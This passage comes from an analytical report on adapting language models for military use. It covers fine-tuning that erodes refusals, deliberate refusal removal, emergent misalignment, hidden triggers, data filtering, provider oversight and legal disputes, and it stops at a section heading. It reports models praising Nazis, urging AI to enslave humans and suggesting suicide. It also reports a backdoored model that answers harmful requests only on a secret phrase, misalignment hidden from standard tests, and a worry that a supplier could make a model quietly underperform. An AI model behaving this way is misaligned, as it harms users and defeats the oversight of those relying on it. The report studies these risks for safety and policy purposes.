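Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests with helpful answers.

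GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the worst possible harm score to 5.5% of the harmful instructions before the training and 31.8% afterwards. The Llama model's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on two other harmless datasets had similar effects.

Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training may weaken because the model forgets some of it while learning new material, or because practice at being helpful works against its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a developer that tested only a few kinds of request could have missed the problem.

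Mixing 250 examples of good refusals into the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further; the rate was 22.1%, still four times the original model's rate.

These models are now very old, but the problem persists. *GradShield* (2026) cites a large body of evidence that harmless fine-tuning reduces refusals, and warns that small choices in how researchers test a model can greatly change how safe it looks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to specialist training that rewards a model for doing the task but not for keeping its old limits.

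Military fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. EdgeRunner built EdgeRunner 20B by training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The military version learned a great deal about military work but still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original, a difference of less than one question. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) also reports almost no loss on general tests.

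It isn't clear why this case differs from the 2023 experiments. OpenAI may have given the newer model stronger safety training, or the military records may have contained fewer examples of complying with requests. The figures also cover only questions that soldiers might legitimately ask, so the model could have become more willing to help with fraud, for example, without changing them.

### A worked example

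EdgeRunner next altered the weights of its military model specifically to reduce refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues published results for several versions, each altered to a different degree. The table compares the starting model with two of them.

| Measure | Before | Moderate change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' questions answered | 3.0% | 69.5% | 93.1% |
| Veterans' questions refused | 96.7% | 29.0% | Not given |
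| Harmful nonmilitary requests refused | About 95% | 57% | 10% |
| Average score on military tasks | Baseline | 2.0% lower | 14.3% lower |
| Average score on general tests | Baseline | 2.3% lower | 5.6% lower |
| Score on TruthfulQA | Baseline | 13.0% lower | 17.3% lower |

After the moderate change, the model refused about 64 of the 221 questions, down from about 214, and answered about 154, up from 7. Its military skills declined little on average, so the change succeeded by the measures a military customer would probably check first.

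The loss was greater, at 13%, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions about subjects such as health and law. FitzGerald and colleagues found that when a heavily altered model failed a task the original had got right, its reasoning was as long as the original's but contained more mistakes.

Refusals also fell where soldiers didn't need them to. The altered model refused only 57% of a set of harmful requests unrelated to military work, compared with about 95% for a barely altered version of the starting model. The researchers used these requests in making the change, so this isn't an independent test, but it is strong evidence that the change affected refusals in general.

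FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model should lose only the safety behaviours that get in the way of a mission and keep the others, which might include refusing to harass or impersonate people. They call the alteration a stopgap and say the lasting solution is to build a military model from the start without the training that causes the unwanted refusals. This approach might be more selective, but they haven't yet published results for a model built this way.

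The results also do not show how the altered model would respond to an unlawful military request, such as one to plan an attack on a hospital, because the veterans wrote only legitimate questions.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the training data didn't cover. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case of this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

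The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the 2026 *Nature* article by Betley's team. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In one answer it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment.

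The team also trained one set of control models on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but in the second set's examples, users requested it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code couldn't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the purpose mattered, because giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it is helpful, while slipping it to an unsuspecting customer implies bad intentions.

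This is fairly good news for military developers, because a model that learns to help an identified officer with a lawful task is more like the one that helped the teacher. But the protection wasn't complete. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4.1 and worded the test questions to resemble the training examples, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The risk therefore seems to vary a lot between models.

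Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. This could matter to an army that trains a model on old manuals or intelligence reports, because subtle errors are also harder for staff to find.

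Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing activity inside the model before and after training. They found several patterns linked to bad behaviour, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Part of the explanation is probably that a model can imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples push it towards a nasty one. However, according to Nature Asia, how the behaviour spreads between tasks remains unclear.

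The most relevant of these results for military use concerns a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. The model showed no general misalignment, and Wang and colleagues traced its misalignment score of 7% to a few narrow areas. This gives some reason to doubt the warning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that a defence ministry training a model to refuse less might accidentally get one that deceives its users and sabotages systems.

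One of those areas was serious, however. The model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it, and OpenAI didn't know about this behaviour before the study. Further fine-tuning on harmless human writing made it worse. Removing refusals can leave faults that nobody thinks to look for, even if it doesn't turn a model against its users. A soldier in distress might encounter one of these faults in a model that performs well at logistics.

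The same study gives mixed evidence on whether safety training protects a model from later bad data. When the researchers fine-tuned models on examples of bad advice, those with and without safety training became about equally misaligned. When they rewarded models for their own bad answers, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. A military model without refusals might therefore need closer supervision if its developer later trained it using rewards.

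It is also unclear how often emergent misalignment occurs. Betley's team relied on only eight main questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* uses 240 in what it describes as the largest systematic evaluation so far. It finds that models master the intended task before they become misaligned, so a developer might avoid some of the damage by stopping the training sooner.

### Can more training repair the damage?

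Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after learning insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with coding, reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some didn't quite return to their original levels.

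A developer that adapts a model for an armed force can test it, notice that something is wrong, and retrain it with very little effort. This weakens the most pessimistic interpretation of Betley's experiment.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can be hard to notice. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, much as a real training set might contain a few bad examples among many good ones. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format that resembled code.

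In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes, and the only poisonous ones were for fish. The models passed the standard test but sometimes gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. Military cues could trigger misaligned behaviour in the same way. If the flawed examples in a training set all used a standard message format, a model might pass every civilian test and give misaligned answers only when an officer used that format. Nobody has publicly shown this in a military model, but the possibility is a good reason to test with realistic military prompts.

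Training on good data afterwards reduced misalignment more than mixing good data with the bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. When prompted in the code format, the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate on the ordinary test. That rate hardly matters for a chatbot that fills in travel forms, but a system that analyses thousands of intelligence reports a day could produce several misaligned answers daily.

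Someone can also deliberately hide a model's bad behaviour from ordinary safety checks. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave very harmful answers to only 4.2% of harmful instructions in a normal test, but to 63.3% when the instructions included a secret phrase.

Military secrecy makes safety problems harder to fix. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that when a company finds a safety problem after fine-tuning, it may not know which examples caused it or whether the customer will train the model again on different data. If the examples are classified, most of the company's engineers can't look at them. The paper also warns that good performance on the intended task doesn't show that safety training has survived, as EdgeRunner's figures illustrate.

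A model's internal activity may give early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the "toxic persona" pattern became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their behavioural tests showed any misalignment. But checking for this pattern requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers wouldn't have for a sealed military model.

### Which protections last longer?

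A model can't reveal something it never learned, so developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

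The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless text, as an ordinary organisation might. This didn't increase the models' dangerous knowledge, but the same fine-tuning quickly disabled a safeguard that developers add after the main training. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach them the missing material, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

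Ten thousand steps cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 for someone with suitable data and the skill to use it. In their experiments with specialised biology models, restoring the lost abilities cost at most about $80. Filtering therefore protects well against accidental loss of the safeguard during military adaptation, but much less well against a determined thief who has copied the weights.

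Developers may be able to make withheld knowledge harder for a model to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with a billion weights. Relearning it then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after filtering alone. The model was very small by commercial standards, so it is too early to know whether this would work on a model an army would want to use.

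*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. In O'Brien's tests, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

This second limit could be useful to armed forces. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and let the model look it up only for trusted customers, such as a military unit that defends against biological weapons. Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which developers confine sensitive knowledge to a small part of the weights during training. The developers can then produce one version with that part for trusted users and one without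 it for everyone else.

Neither approach does much about most military requests. An army needs a model with knowledge of weapons, tactics and terrorism, but much of that knowledge is also useful for history lessons and news reports, so a developer can hardly filter it all out of a public model. For these subjects, safety depends on which requests the model refuses, and fine-tuning can change that.

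External safeguards avoid this problem because they don't depend on the weights. A filter that blocks a certain kind of request will keep blocking it however the model behind it changes. Such filters probably caused the blank replies in FitzGerald's experiment, which made up 12.8% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results. The model itself refused another 33.5%.

The same independence makes external safeguards easy to switch off. FitzGerald and colleagues counted the blank replies separately because a military customer could have the filters changed or removed much more easily than it could alter the model. How long these safeguards last therefore depends on who operates them and what the contract says. A filter that screens for dangerous topics may also miss a subtly dishonest answer, a kind of failure that emergent misalignment could produce.

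### Do these results apply to real military versions?

The experiments differ from real military adaptation in important ways. Betley's team trained models only on bad examples, which no sensible developer would do. Qi's models had safety training from 2023. EdgeRunner used a crude method to alter a model small enough to run on local equipment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have far more money and expertise, and they can repeat safety training after any military fine-tuning.

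A carefully prepared military version of ChatGPT or Gemini would therefore be unlikely to turn broadly malicious. The training data would be mostly accurate, the purpose would be legitimate, and developers now know to test for the effect. A military version that keeps the public weights avoids this danger altogether.

The loss of unrelated refusals is a more realistic worry. It doesn't require bad data, and it happened in the 2023 training on harmless data and again when EdgeRunner deliberately changed its model in 2026. A large company could probably limit the loss by testing many kinds of request and retraining the model. But a customer that wants fewer refusals has little reason to complain when too many disappear, so the company would have to look for the problem itself.

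Independent researchers have not yet published a study comparing a deployed military model with the model it came from. EdgeRunner's comparison is the closest, but the company was testing its own product, and it measured refusals and accuracy, not deception or other changes in conduct. The company has since worked with the US Army on another model, EdgeRunner-Camo. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports that this model reduced errors by up to 37% on new Army tests. That figure measures task performance, which can improve while safety gets worse.

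The companies may have run such comparisons privately. But Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces have adopted language models much faster than anyone can test them for real-world risks, and that AI companies set most of their own safety standards. According to the analysis, the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or advice on military decisions. A model could pass all of its company's usual tests, and the company would still know little about how it would behave in a targeting cell.

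Even a simple comparison of a model's public and military versions would be useful. Testers could give both versions the same lawful military requests, unlawful military requests, ordinary harmful requests, and unrelated questions in military formats. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends repeating a fixed set of safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, because there is no reliable way yet to certify that a model has stayed safe. The Defense Department could keep the questions secret and publish only the refusal rates for each group of questions.

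## Who can limit the military use of a shared AI service?

Tests can show which requests a military model refuses, but someone still has to decide what armed forces may use it for and notice when they break the rules. A provider can write limits into its contract, run external safeguards, and switch the service off. Law can forbid a use that the contract allows, but courts usually act only after someone brings them evidence.

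Limiting military use depends on knowing what the customer is doing. The measures that hide military work from spies tend to hide it from the provider too, so a more isolated system is usually harder for its provider to oversee.

| Where the AI runs | What the provider can observe | What it can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer service | Prompts and answers, within its privacy rules | Block requests or close the account |
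| Ordinary cloud that an army rents | Bills, amounts of storage and types of service, but usually not content | End the subscription |
| Classified cloud with the provider's filters and cleared staff | Whatever the customer lets them examine | Adjust the filters, withdraw staff or end the contract |
| The customer's own sealed network | Almost nothing | Withhold new versions or go to court |
| Weights that anyone can download | Nothing | Complain that the user broke the licence |

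### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The military's own servers did not have enough space for them. After the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped build a separate area of Azure that the unit could use from its own bases.

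Leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources told them that the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

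Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees, it announced that it had no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were on Microsoft's own machines, so those limits don't explain why the review missed them.

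A better explanation is that Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' files. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, and the investigators again did not open the ministry's files. They worked from Microsoft's own business data, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the report by showing that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September 2025, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

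Some of Microsoft's staff may have known more. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and could easily have guessed the rest. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel hadn't been fully open with headquarters. Several of those who managed the projects had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists. Microsoft maintains that it didn't know about the surveillance. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all, which is hard to reconcile with what the company found a few weeks later.

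It is doubtful whether the shutdown ended the surveillance. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military holds. An Israeli security official said the decision did "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces. Officials have an obvious reason to say so, but the unit did have another place to store its data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*, which reproduces the Guardian's reporting, cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

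Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises closer checks before signing national security contracts, reviews when a project or the political situation changes, and clearer rules for employees who hold foreign security clearances. Staff can also report concerns anonymously. None of these steps involves inspecting a military customer's data, so Microsoft will still depend on its own records, its employees and the press. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other services, including translation.

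Law played a smaller part than Israeli officials had feared. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force a cloud company to hand over data or restrict its services. It pointed to French and German laws that require companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations. The US Defense Department largely avoids this risk by keeping its data under American jurisdiction, but that also removes one of the few outside checks on how it uses that data.

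### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic tried to set the limits in its contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the court's opinion at length, reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth publicly directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government keep a supplier out of defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or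 sabotage. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the department more often gives the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. On 6 March its chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. It won the one in California. In late August, a federal judge called the supply chain risk designation in that case "unlawful retaliation" and found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

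In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has so far sided with the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during an ongoing war, according to their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic could be enough to justify the designation.

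The same two judges ruled for the department on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it wouldn't perform work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

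The fear that Katsas described makes more sense for future versions of Claude than for copies already in use, because Anthropic couldn't readily change weights on a closed network. But the military constantly wants new models, and it can't read a model's weights to check what the developer has trained it to refuse. In principle, any supplier that opposed a use could deliver a model that did that work badly. That includes companies that accepted the department's terms, so the argument depends heavily on how much the department trusts each supplier. The ruling leaves that judgement largely to the defence secretary.

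On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work despite the California ruling.

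### Should a company have a veto?

The government has a serious argument for "all lawful purposes". Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide when the country fights and what its forces may do, and courts can enforce the law. Anthropic is unelected and can change its policies whenever it likes. If each developer set its own limits, what soldiers were permitted to do would depend on which developer's model they were using.

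Supplier control also makes military planning harder, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised the California decision for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Even Khlaaf, usually a critic of military AI, agrees that states should set the limits.

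This argument is weaker where the law is unclear or out of date. Surveillance law developed around wiretaps and searches, but an AI model can combine location and purchase records with other data that a government can simply buy. The argument is also weaker when the use is secret, because voters and judges can't do much about a use they never hear of, and the provider may be the only outsider able to notice it.

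A right to choose lawful uses doesn't imply a right to punish a company for refusing them. The department could have stopped buying Claude and let the contract lapse. The department says contractors had built Claude into military systems, so ending its own purchases would have left the model in place. That can justify removing Claude from those systems, but it doesn't explain why an ordinary contract requirement wouldn't have been enough.

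### Civilian and military customers share the consequences

The dispute quickly affected companies that had no part in it. As MeriTalk describes it, the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts but not for civilian work. Many companies can't easily separate the two. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude to write navigation software for airliners and puts some of the same code in a military transport. The company might have to find out which parts Claude wrote, or stop using Claude for the whole project to be safe.

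Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It gave those estimates while seeking urgent relief, and the judges described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". Other suppliers still have reason to worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, which represents technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), so its alarm isn't surprising. But CCIA is right that a company choosing an AI model for its civilian business now has to consider whether the developer might fall out with the Pentagon.

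The break also caused problems for the military, which had relied on one company's model for classified work. It needed that model during a war while telling contractors that it was too risky to use. The department had required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the company's lawyers pointed out the contradiction. The department could reasonably answer that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than phasing it out.

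The 180 days ended on 2 September. Vincent reported that eight days later, about a tenth of the classified work still hadn't moved, although Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Officials had missed their own deadline unless they had granted exceptions.

The move to several suppliers gives each one less power to insist on limits, because the department can send the work to a competitor. Unit 8200 apparently had the same option when Microsoft disabled its services.

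### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI says it has three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. It argues that its deal protects these limits better than Anthropic's original contract did, because the deal relies on more than a usage policy.

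The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as computers in drones or vehicles. OpenAI says the filters it runs let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers monitor the system's use. If the department breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

These arrangements address the conflict between isolation and oversight by putting some of the provider's safeguards and people inside the closed network. They could catch an obvious violation, such as a request to track every protester in a city. But if an analyst asks for a summary of somebody's messages, a filter can't tell from the text alone whether a court has approved the surveillance. OpenAI's staff would have to ask, and the customer would have to let them see the answer.

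Microsoft's experience in Israel is a warning about relying on cleared employees. They can see secret work, but their clearance limits what they can tell colleagues at headquarters, and some may feel more loyal to the customer's mission than to their employer's policies. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what its staff should do if they see a violation they aren't allowed to describe.

The contract's wording has attracted the most criticism. It permits use for "all lawful purposes", the principle that Anthropic rejected. It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The restriction doesn't apply if none of these requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. The Intercept concludes that the deal allows any use the government considers legal.

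On 2 March OpenAI announced added text that rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring people in the United States, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. These changes improve on the first version, but they also suggest that "all lawful purposes" had left some doubt about purchased data, the kind of gap critics of the phrase had in mind. The word "deliberately" leaves some room for monitoring that the department calls accidental.

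OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy won't weaken the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text cites the department's directive on autonomous weapons by date, which supports this claim, but elsewhere it refers only to "applicable law", which would normally include later changes. The full contract may be clearer, but it isn't public.

Keeping the model in the cloud protects more reliably against a weapon that carries its own copy of the model and chooses targets without any connection. It protects less against a weapon that stays connected, or against software that passes the cloud model's recommendations to other systems. OpenAI is confident that its agreement prevents fully autonomous weapons, but in the latter two cases the protection would come from the filters and the contract.

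OpenAI's control over its filters gives it much the same power that the court let the department treat as a security risk in Anthropic's case. If OpenAI tightened a filter, a request that officers considered lawful could stop working. The department accepted this possibility, perhaps because it trusts OpenAI more or expects it never to use the power. Ending the contract would be a bold step for OpenAI after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms.

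### The EU's military exemption

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, suggested that the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon couldn't happen in the same way in Europe. If so, the EU's AI Act is probably not the reason, because it leaves military use almost entirely to national governments and international law.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers both public bodies and private companies. Recital 24, in the Act's introduction, explains how to treat systems with mixed uses. Recitals guide courts but aren't binding in the way articles are. The table applies to a company that sells one model to both banks and armies.

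| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company builds a separate system on the model and sells it only to armies. | No, even if the weights are identical to the public ones. |
| The company sells the same system to banks and armies. | Yes, the company must comply, but an army's military use stays outside the Act. |
| An army takes a civilian system and uses it for military work. | Not to that use. |
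| Police or a relief agency borrow an army's system. | Yes, and the new user must make sure that the system complies. |

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications, and a model is one component of it. Developers that put general-purpose models on the European market have separate duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, testing it for serious risks. The military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only systems, so a developer can't avoid these duties for its public model by also supplying an army. The military copy may benefit from tests on the public model, but later fine-tuning can undo safety training. The Act doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests on a purely military system.

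Even on the civilian side, some of the strictest rules don't apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, including many that assess people for loans or jobs, and require measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until the earlier date, a bank's loan-scoring system and an army's targeting system can run on the same model without either meeting the high-risk requirements.

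The word "exclusively" gives companies a reason to sell the military version as a separate product. A new name, contract and login may be enough to make it separate, even if the military and civilian products still share weights, engineers and a building.

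## When may a data centre that serves both be attacked?

A company that sells separate military and civilian products may still run both in the same building, which an enemy can bomb. The law of armed conflict protects civilian property, but a data centre can lose this protection if an army uses it to fight. Its civilian customers could then lose their services and records in a lawful attack, although they took no part in the war and couldn't have known who else was renting machines there.

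This problem was mostly theoretical until March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres in military history, while Just Security described it as unprecedented and perhaps the first. By October, Russia and Ukraine were also attacking each other's data centres.

### The attacks of 2026

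The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike, while Amazon said that a drone had landed close to the building. Just Security couldn't tell whether Iran had narrowly missed the site or was aiming at something else. Iran's intended target matters because the law treats an attack on a civilian building differently from accidental damage to one.

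Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that AWS can usually cope with losing one data centre because others in the same zone take over its work. But the strikes affected two of the three zones in the UAE. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of Amazon's notices to customers, describes both as "significantly impaired". The third zone kept running, though some services there had trouble because they relied on the other two.

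People in the UAE couldn't use some banking and food-delivery apps, and the data centres were still not working normally 11 days later. Customers elsewhere hardly noticed. Chan points out that earlier faults in AWS software had caused outages around the world, so a drone strike did less harm to most AWS customers than those faults did.

Iran continued its attacks in the spring. On 31 March its state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to Georgia Tech. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

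In July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired missiles at Amazon's sites in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guard called this retaliation for US strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Amazon didn't confirm the attack on its public status page, but the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reports that European satellite images showed damage at Amazon sites in Zallaq and Askar. It also cites ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflicts, as recording hits on 18 and 21 July on a telecoms data centre that hosted AWS services. After another strike on Zallaq on 24 July, the Guard claimed to have destroyed "the remnants" of the site, according to METIS's *UAV event in Bahrain on Fri 24th July 2026* (2026).

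In September, Amazon announced that it had given up on recovering data held only in one of its UAE zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was offline after damage to several zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*; Arab News, 2026, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*). According to StatusGator, Amazon was still trying to recover what it could from the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March.

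Amazon said most customers had restarted their services in other regions from backups or from copies they could still reach. The database company MongoDB warned its customers on 3 September that they had no way to recover data held only in the Bahrain region. Amazon plans to replace the equipment but hasn't said when service will return.

Much less is known about the data centres in Tehran. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two on 5 March. Georgia Tech cites a Jerusalem Post report that a missile hit another, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, on 11 March. The missile apparently came from US or Israeli forces.

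DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), from a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that in about a week in October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six large data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. They also hit a site used by the Russian bank Sberbank. The outages affected taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Ukraine described the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on its own data centres and telecommunications sites.

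DIESL considers Russia more exposed than Ukraine. Ukraine moved its most important government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russian policy and Western sanctions have kept Russia's at home. Moving systems abroad protects them from a neighbouring enemy, but a foreign company's data centre can also be caught up in a war, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf found.

### What Iran said about the Amazon sites

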